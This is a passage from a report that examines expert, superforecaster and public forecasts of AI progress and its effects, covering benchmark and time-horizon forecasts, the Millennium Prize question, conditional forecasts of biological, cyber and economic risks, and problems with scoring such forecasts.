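|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, the three easier tiers | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | About 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

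The first three forecasts are the median expert's, and the last is what Todd says most panelists expected.

On FrontierMath, AI passed the median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. Many experts with above-median forecasts also guessed too low, since only 23% of the panel had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. In the summer of 2025, several panelists answering a question about mathematics pointed out that AI solved fewer than 10% of the harder Tier 4 problems. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on that tier.

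The programming forecast failed even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute collected it between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had since scored 33%, equal to the median forecast for 2030.

A reader commented on that post that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the four best systems had solved one each, though between them they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a system that could solve 14% of them in the long run would still solve five or more about 5% of the time by luck. A lucky result is more likely still because many companies test many systems and only the best score counts. But luck can't explain the 53% that Todd reports. If that test set also had 15 problems, the system solved eight, and a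 system with a long-run rate of 14% would solve eight or more less than once in 2,000 attempts.

The forecast of work hours is harder to judge because the panelists started from a figure that was later revised upward. The institute told them that generative AI had assisted 2% of US work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of an economics paper. The paper's later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who said 4% for the end of 2025 were predicting that the share would double. The share reached 5.7%, about 40% above the revised starting figure. If the two figures are comparable, the panelists underestimated how much people would use AI at work but overestimated how fast that use would grow.

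Todd gives two reasons for making similar errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%. A forecast that a score will keep gaining two points a year will therefore be too low once the score reaches the middle of its range, where it rises fastest.

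These comparisons overstate how pessimistic the panel was, because early checks mostly reveal underestimates. Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. But the choice of examples can't explain errors as large as those on FrontierMath and programming.

### The time-horizon forecasts

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of METR's stricter time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for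 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Going by METR's publication dates, the horizon had risen in under three weeks by most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' two forecasts imply very different growth rates. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so getting there in 2030 would mean that each doubling took about two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, perhaps because companies would run short of computing power or suitable training tasks. Others may have used 2030 as a round number for something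 a few years away. Asking people to draw the whole path would have distinguished between these explanations.

METR has since added more open-ended work to its test, along with tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

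Faisal doesn't give the success rate for the working-week time horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts. If the rate is 50%, the 80% horizon is shorter than a working week. But if the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours around the beginning of October and will be about 14 hours at the end of the year, four times the experts' median forecast.

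Even a precise figure could be disputed, because long time horizons are hard to measure. In March, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. The longer tasks in the new test should help, but they make its results less comparable with the 1.5 hours that panelists started from. The measure also mostly reflects work that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful.

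### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In August and September 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast whether AI would solve or substantially help solve one of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts.

| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 20% | 60% |
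| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Many of those with high forecasts relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Some sceptics replied that competition problems take an afternoon and use known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

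In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The panel's question did not resolve as Yes, though, because its criteria require the Clay institute to recognise the solution. Under the institute's rules, a qualifying outlet must publish the solution, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If AI only assisted with the solution, LEAP also requires that five specialists would call the AI's part "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

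The earliest possible date for recognition is therefore autumn 2028, or later if a journal takes time to publish the proof. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as No, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The 2030 question could resolve as Yes or No. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, came more than seven years after publication.

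Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2% because, under the two-year rule, only a solution published by the end of 2025 could qualify. Other panelists made the same point, but the median was still 10%, so many panelists were probably forecasting when AI would find a proof. AI has since found one, but LEAP will score their forecasts under the two-year rule. In a Delphi, all the panelists would have learned about the rule in a second round.

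The official score could therefore be badly misleading. A forecaster who gave 10% for 2027 will earn an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even if they never expected AI to find a proof so soon. If the Clay institute takes until 2032 to recognise the solution, the 2030 question would also resolve as No. That outcome is 1.8 times as likely under a forecast of 10% as under a forecast of 50%, so the sceptics would gain credit from a delay in awarding the prize.

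If recognition comes by 2030, a forecaster who said 20% will get a poor Brier score of 0.64, but one outcome is not enough to judge calibration. If a forecaster gave each of 30 independent events a 20% chance, ten or more would happen only about 6% of the time if the forecasts were calibrated, but 82% of the time if the true probability were 40%. Thirty correlated questions about AI would provide much less evidence.

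A single outcome is more useful for comparing people who disagreed. Mayland's forecast makes recognition by 2030 twice as likely as the median expert's does, and a forecast of 50% makes it five times as likely as one of 10%. If it happens, that would be a modest reason to trust the person with the higher forecast more on similar questions.

LEAP's experts still did better than researchers in a large survey from December 2024. Todd reports that the survey's more than 1,000 respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind. The LEAP medians imply an even chance by about 2037, under a stricter rule that adds at least two years. Todd had forecast a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

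### A share of votes reported as a probability

In Wave 1, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at most kinds of work. The institute asked them what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert said 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The first version of the white paper presented these numbers as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

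In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. The pseudonymous writer titotal took up the argument with the institute and then explained it in an essay. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will say so. If it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share the expert should expect is

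0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20 = 36%

The calculation also works in reverse. An expert who has the same view of the panel and answers 23% must believe that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. The table shows how much the relation between these two numbers depends on what the expert expects of the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Answer from an expert who believes 23% | Belief of an expert who answers 23% |
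|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 18% | 33% |

The two numbers are the same in the first row because that panel is unanimous and always right. An expert's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares. If the penalty were instead proportional to the error, the expert in the second row should answer 20%, the more likely of the two results.

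Hardly anybody does this arithmetic in the middle of a survey. titotal's more serious complaint is that nobody knows which question the panelists answered. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one panelist, a superforecaster, admitted to answering as if the institute had asked for the probability of rapid progress. If most panelists did that, the first version of the report described their beliefs roughly correctly even though it misstated the question.

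The institute accepted the criticism and changed the paper to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed to make clear that panelists choose the best match of three, so a vote for a scenario doesn't mean that everything in it came true. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less had no lower option.

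### Settling questions by a later vote

The institute defended asking about a future vote. If people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, a direct question would have no answer to score forecasts against, but a vote would produce one. This method resembles reciprocal scoring in that people predict other people's judgments, but the judges will have seen what happened by the time they vote.

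Karger also argued that the method separates a person's own opinion from the group's. A panelist who would call any outcome rapid can still predict correctly that most others won't. But as titotal replied, a researcher can't tell from one number whether a forecaster expects rapid progress or expects the panel to judge badly. Titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability of rapid progress, even though nobody can score it, and asking what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. With both answers, a researcher could work out what each person believes about AI and about the panel.

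Karger said none of the report's five main findings depended on this question. Titotal agreed that the error didn't undermine the rest of the report, but pointed out that few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers were likely to quote this one.

A vote has other weaknesses. Panelists leave and new ones join, so the voters of 2030 may not have the outlook forecasters expected. Voters who made forecasts also have a reason to vote for the outcome they predicted, although one vote among 339 moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points. Panelists might also change their idea of rapid progress as they get used to better systems.

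### When the panel expects AGI

In Wave 8, the institute used a vote again but avoided the earlier confusion by asking about a clear event. It asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

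The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, their middle estimate for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a middle estimate of 2047.

The median estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the median chance of that, 80%, by the 50% chance that AGI then arrives by 2050 gives a rough overall chance of 40%. AGI becomes as likely as not overall in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Panelists might also take some time to agree that AGI had arrived, which would push their dates later. The institute has committed to only three years of surveys, so the panel may no longer exist when a vote is needed.

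### How expected impact changed

Wave 8 was also the first time the institute repeated a question from Wave 1. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, so the answers show how expectations of impact changed, but not whether expected AGI dates did. Panelists used a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

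| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so the change can't be due to different people responding. Most changed their estimates little, but about 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The increases and decreases mostly offset each other, leaving a small rise in the average.

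The superforecasters moved closer to the experts, roughly halving the gap from 0.36 levels to 0.17. In the XPT, the two groups had not converged on the most divisive questions after months of argument. Nine months of AI news may have persuaded superforecasters more than experts' arguments did, though expected impact is also a less divisive subject than extinction.

The changes are small compared with the errors in the panel's technical forecasts. By spring 2026, AI had scored well above the median expert's 2030 forecast for difficult programming problems, yet experts raised their estimate of AI's impact by only a fifth of a level. This is reasonable if they think adoption limits AI's impact more than ability does, but it would be a mistake if the abilities they underestimated turn out to matter as much as the benchmarks' creators hoped.

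### The summer 2026 waves

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about the dangers of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for AI catastrophe and extinction.

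Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released both models. A panelist who foresaw the government stepping in within weeks would therefore have gained nothing from it.

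Wave 10, in June and July, was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026. Researchers can soon test that forecast by offering people money to stop using AI.

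## Expert forecasts of what would follow from advances in AI

The LEAP experts' median forecast is a 62% chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050. An official can learn from this how worried the experts are, but not what would raise or lower the risk. The official may need to know whether a new model's high score on a virology test makes an attack more likely, or how much a law on DNA suppliers would help. To help with this, forecasters have to answer conditional questions, in which they give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened.

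### How far an answer should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict whether US unemployment will exceed 10% before 2035, and thinks this depends partly on whether AI can complete month-long research projects by the end of 2027. *CruxBench* (2026), which describes a benchmark for writing intermediate questions of this kind, sets out the standard formula:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

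Here p is today's forecast of the main event, and that forecast will become p₁ if the intermediate question resolves Yes and p₀ if it resolves No. The probability of a Yes is q. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of a Yes on the research projects at 40%, and the chance of high unemployment at 20% after a Yes and 5% after a No. Today's forecast of high unemployment should then be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%.

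A Yes should therefore raise the forecast by nine points, and a No should lower it by six. On average, the answer will move it by 7.2 points (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 6). Some answers would change a forecast dramatically but are so unlikely that they are hardly worth waiting for. If an event with a 1% chance would raise the unemployment forecast from 11% to 60%, the average movement is only about one point.

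The formula also reveals inconsistent answers. A forecaster who gives the condition a 50% chance, and the main event a 20% chance if the condition is met, can't consistently give the main event a 5% chance overall, because the first two numbers imply at least 10%.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build branching sets of intermediate questions about AI risk, so that forecasters could concentrate on the informative ones. The studies below mostly started from conditions that their organisers had chosen.

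### Epidemics and a virology test

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it first without any assumptions and then under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

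| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would require companies to keep their leading models' weights private and prevent users from bypassing the models' restrictions with prompts. Suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies would also have to check customers and orders. Based on the experts' median forecasts, the whole package would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Multiplying the difference of 0.85 percentage points by at least 100,000 deaths gives at least 850 expected deaths a year, which an official could compare with the cost of the measures.

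The second and third rows are harder to reconcile. Helping half of non-experts make a live virus sounds far more dangerous than doing well on a written test, but the median forecast of risk was slightly lower for it. The difference may be noise. Some experts may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI had become much more capable in general, and forecast the risk from that broader change.

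Most survey participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found this by giving o3 and teams of virologists the same test.

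Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the forecast should now rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. But an early pass could mean either that AI is more dangerous than the experts thought, or that the test is easier or less relevant to making a virus than they thought. The second explanation would justify a much smaller increase, because the experts had pictured a pass in a world where AI had advanced unusually fast.

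### What happened when a laboratory trial reported

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their risk estimates by the full amount. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%, and the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include outbreaks costing $1 trillion. The respondents were mostly different people from the original experts, so this is only indirect evidence of how the original experts would have updated.

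The survey's main purpose was to forecast the results of a randomised trial. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet with several language models, some without their biosecurity safeguards.

| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
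|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, these outcomes correspond to five people and four. The trial is therefore too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but a true success rate of 27% would almost never produce so few successes. Virologists know how hard the work is for trained people, and still overestimated novices more than anyone else did. (The differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.)

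After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if, in a repeat, 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They thought such a result was unlikely soon, since their median forecast of the success rate with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

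Forecasters had underestimated AI's score on a virology test and overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. The first result alone would have given an official good reason to worry more, and the second would have reversed part of that increase. The test and the laboratory trial involved different models, tasks and people, so neither result cancels out the other.

### Threefold acceleration of AI progress

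In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on what would follow if AI could do AI research. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in machine learning or AI forecasting estimated the chance that progress would become three times as fast.

The question measured progress by "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

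| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap between the groups from 12 points to 2.5, so METR concluded that it would settle most of their disagreement about acceleration. But the experts' median hardly changed. Under the formula, this could be because the experts thought such projects would make little difference, or because they were so confident of AI's success that they would learn nothing new from a Yes. In the second case, the two groups agreed about the consequences but disagreed about how likely the condition was. Each group's probability for the condition is needed to determine which explanation is right.

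The second explanation clearly applied to another condition in the survey, that AI would score above humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Many participants already expected this to happen by 2027, so assuming it hardly changed their forecasts. Their forecasts changed much more when they assumed that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts surveyed thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

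Participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a large gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were divided on this, so the two groups were partly answering different questions.

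With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person can shift it noticeably. METR warned that this made some medians fragile, because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

### Growth and employment under rapid progress

The largest of these studies, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average to answer.

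The participants forecast the US economy first without any assumption about AI progress, and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The scenarios resembled LEAP's. In the slow one, AI could do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it could do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. All three described what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as people, so participants had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it.

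Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 38.6% probability, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP).

| Group | 2025–2029, no assumption | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, no assumption | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
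| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

If machines that outdo people at most tasks added one percentage point to annual growth for twenty years, the economy would be about a fifth larger than it otherwise would. That would still be far below the "explosive growth" that some economists consider possible.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of that fall, equivalent to roughly ten million jobs, would be due to AI and the rest to other causes such as an ageing population. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth.

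The forecasts made without any assumption about AI progress don't show most of this. The 2.5% figure partly reflects the low probability the economists give to rapid progress, but an official who saw only that figure might conclude that they expect AI to change little. The economists were also more uncertain about growth in the rapid scenario. The middle 80% of their combined forecast for growth by 2030 ran from 0.7% to 4.6% without any assumption, and from 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress.

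Conditional forecasts can also separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about its economic effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 4% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about the chance of rapid progress. If both instead give it a 20% chance and still expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the other 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%. That difference comes entirely from their views about how rapid progress would affect growth.

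Karger and colleagues broke down the variance in the economists' actual forecasts and found that, for long-run outcomes, the economists disagreed more about the effects of AI advances than about how far AI will advance. More benchmark results would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved. Evidence on how firms use capable systems, and what happens to their output and staff, would resolve more of it.

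The researchers checked whether each person's conditional and overall forecasts were consistent, and invited people to correct any that weren't. The corrections changed the group results little. Nonresponse is a harder problem. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and the economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the responses to adjust for experience and region made little difference, but this weighting has the same limits as LEAP's.

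### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

In all of these studies, people were asked to forecast a large and distant result directly from an advance in AI. SaferAI, a French organisation that works on AI risk management, breaks the path from advance to result into smaller steps and asks experts about each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

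| Step | Where the numbers or choices come from |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose representative attacks | SaferAI's researchers, with four cybersecurity experts |
| 2. Divide each attack into factors | SaferAI's researchers, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics |
| 3. Estimate the harm without AI | Incident data and case studies, with an expert reviewing each model |
| 4. Choose benchmarks that indicate AI's ability | SaferAI's researchers, who chose two sets of hacking tasks |
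| 5. Estimate how each factor changes as AI solves harder tasks | Nine experts for one attack, language models for the others |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Computer simulation |

For each attack, the expected annual damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

When a forecast multiplies several estimates, modest errors in the same direction produce a large error in the total. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million a year. If forecasters expected AI to raise all four factors by half, they would predict about five times as much damage. If each factor actually rose by a quarter, the damage would be only 2.4 times as high.

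The experts' judgment matters most in the fifth step, because nobody has data linking a benchmark score to the number of criminals who will attempt ransomware attacks. SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss and estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the organisers direct the discussion to the parameters on which first estimates differ most. For an attack on a small company, each expert gave a best guess, a range and a reason for each of about 50 combinations of factor and benchmark task. SaferAI approached 43 experts for this exercise, and nine agreed to take part.

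The experts gave fairly similar probabilities but disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert gave a figure with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues describe all their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

#### Two groups and one piece of evidence

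An earlier pilot shows how much estimates can depend on how experts interpret a benchmark. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have already broken into a large company's systems develop and install malware. They told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25%, then asked them to estimate it for AI that could solve each of five increasingly hard hacking puzzles. The easiest puzzle had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours.

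The organisers split the experts into two groups that received the same material. For the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of the other gave 33%. The first group thought an AI that could solve the puzzle would make up for criminals' limited skills. The second thought real malware work was too messy for success at isolated puzzles to mean much.

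SaferAI would have reported that such an AI more than doubles the chance of success if it had run only the first group, and an increase of about a third if it had run only the second. Trials of people attempting realistic attacks with and without AI could resolve this disagreement, but more puzzles would not, as the researchers acknowledge.

Wording also caused confusion. The organisers excluded two people who had misread the question, and others asked whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Misunderstanding a condition can cause a large error when a forecast combines several steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the previous one succeeded. The chance of completing all three is 22%. An expert who instead gives the overall chance of reaching and completing each step will answer 60%, 36% and 22%, and the model will multiply these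 to get less than 5%.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with panels of language models and found a persistent gap between the models' answers and the human experts'. The gap was explained by an ambiguity about conditions in the question, and rewording the question brought the estimates into agreement. Reconvening a human panel would have been much harder, since a three-round Delphi typically takes three or four months.

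#### Biological risk

There is even less evidence for biology. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, uses a six-parameter model to estimate the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The estimate rises from 0.15% to 1% if AI lets more science graduates synthesise pathogens. The numbers are one author's estimates, though six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed them and gave their own.

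Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used SaferAI's approach to look for a level of expected harm at which AI companies should have to act. For biology, they concluded that the evidence could not support a number. For cyberattacks, they produced a number but set the parameters themselves, and said that a mature version should use estimates from an IDEA panel. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

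### Conditions that are signs and not causes

Officials usually ask a conditional question because they want to know what a policy would do. A correct answer can still mislead them, because a law's passage is also evidence about the conditions that led to it. Suppose a serious threat would raise the risk of an epidemic and also make governments much more likely to require DNA screening. Forecasters could then correctly give a higher risk of an epidemic if screening is required than if it isn't, even if screening reduces that risk.

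| | Probability | Chance that the law passes | Epidemic risk without the law | Epidemic risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious threat | 20% | 80% | 3% | 1% |
| No serious threat | 80% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The law cuts the risk by at least half in both rows. But it passes mostly when the threat is serious, so the probability of an epidemic is 0.70% given that the law passes and 0.35% given that it doesn't. An official who compared those two numbers would think the law doubled the risk, but requiring screening in every case would reduce the risk from 0.76% to 0.28%.

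The biosecurity study partly avoids this problem by fixing what AI can do before asking about safeguards, so the last two rows of its table describe a similar threat. The problem affects the economists' forecasts more. Systems that arrive in 2030 can't raise growth in 2025–2029, but the economists expected growth to be 0.8 points higher in those years if progress was rapid. Some of this may come from useful systems that would arrive earlier, and some from heavy investment in data centres, which would both raise growth and speed up AI. A policy that sped up AI by other means would not necessarily bring the same growth.

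Organisers can ask forecasters to imagine that a condition came about by accident, or for a reason unrelated to the main event. The question is then closer to the one an official has in mind, but the forecast is even harder to check because the imagined situation will probably never occur.

### Forecasts that go unscored

Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs. At most one of the economists' three scenarios will come true, and they estimate an 86% chance that the rapid one won't. In that case, their most striking forecasts can never be tested. Forecasters risk little by answering carelessly under an unlikely assumption, and the economists' survey awarded its prizes for good explanations.

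A forecast may be hard to check even when its condition is met. AI has matched the virologists, but it would take about 190 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of ten. Lorenz and Fritz point out that even a real attack would reveal little about the individual steps in SaferAI's models, because its success or failure is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates.

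Researchers can instead score the same people on related questions that do resolve. In the survey about the laboratory trial, the 15 people who did best on 12 such questions put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. After seeing the results, those 15 lowered their estimate to 0.10%. This slightly favors the lower figures, but skill at predicting a trial may not extend to predicting epidemics.

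Randomised trials are the best source of such questions because they also distinguish causes from correlations. Active Site randomly assigned who could use a language model, so a difference between its groups would have been an effect of the models. Forecasters learned the answer within months. They still had to judge how much they could infer about the risk of an epidemic from novices' success in a laboratory, and a larger trial would not remove the need for that judgement.

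## Real-money markets on AI models and companies

Most AI contracts on real-money exchanges settle within weeks or months, so anyone can then compare their prices with what happened. This makes them easier to judge than conditional forecasts of epidemics or of economic growth in the 2040s. But exchanges need questions that an outside source can answer without dispute. For AI, these are usually questions about companies, such as which one leads a ranking, when one will release a model, or what its shares will be worth. The answers are only loosely related to what AI systems can do.

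### What traders can buy

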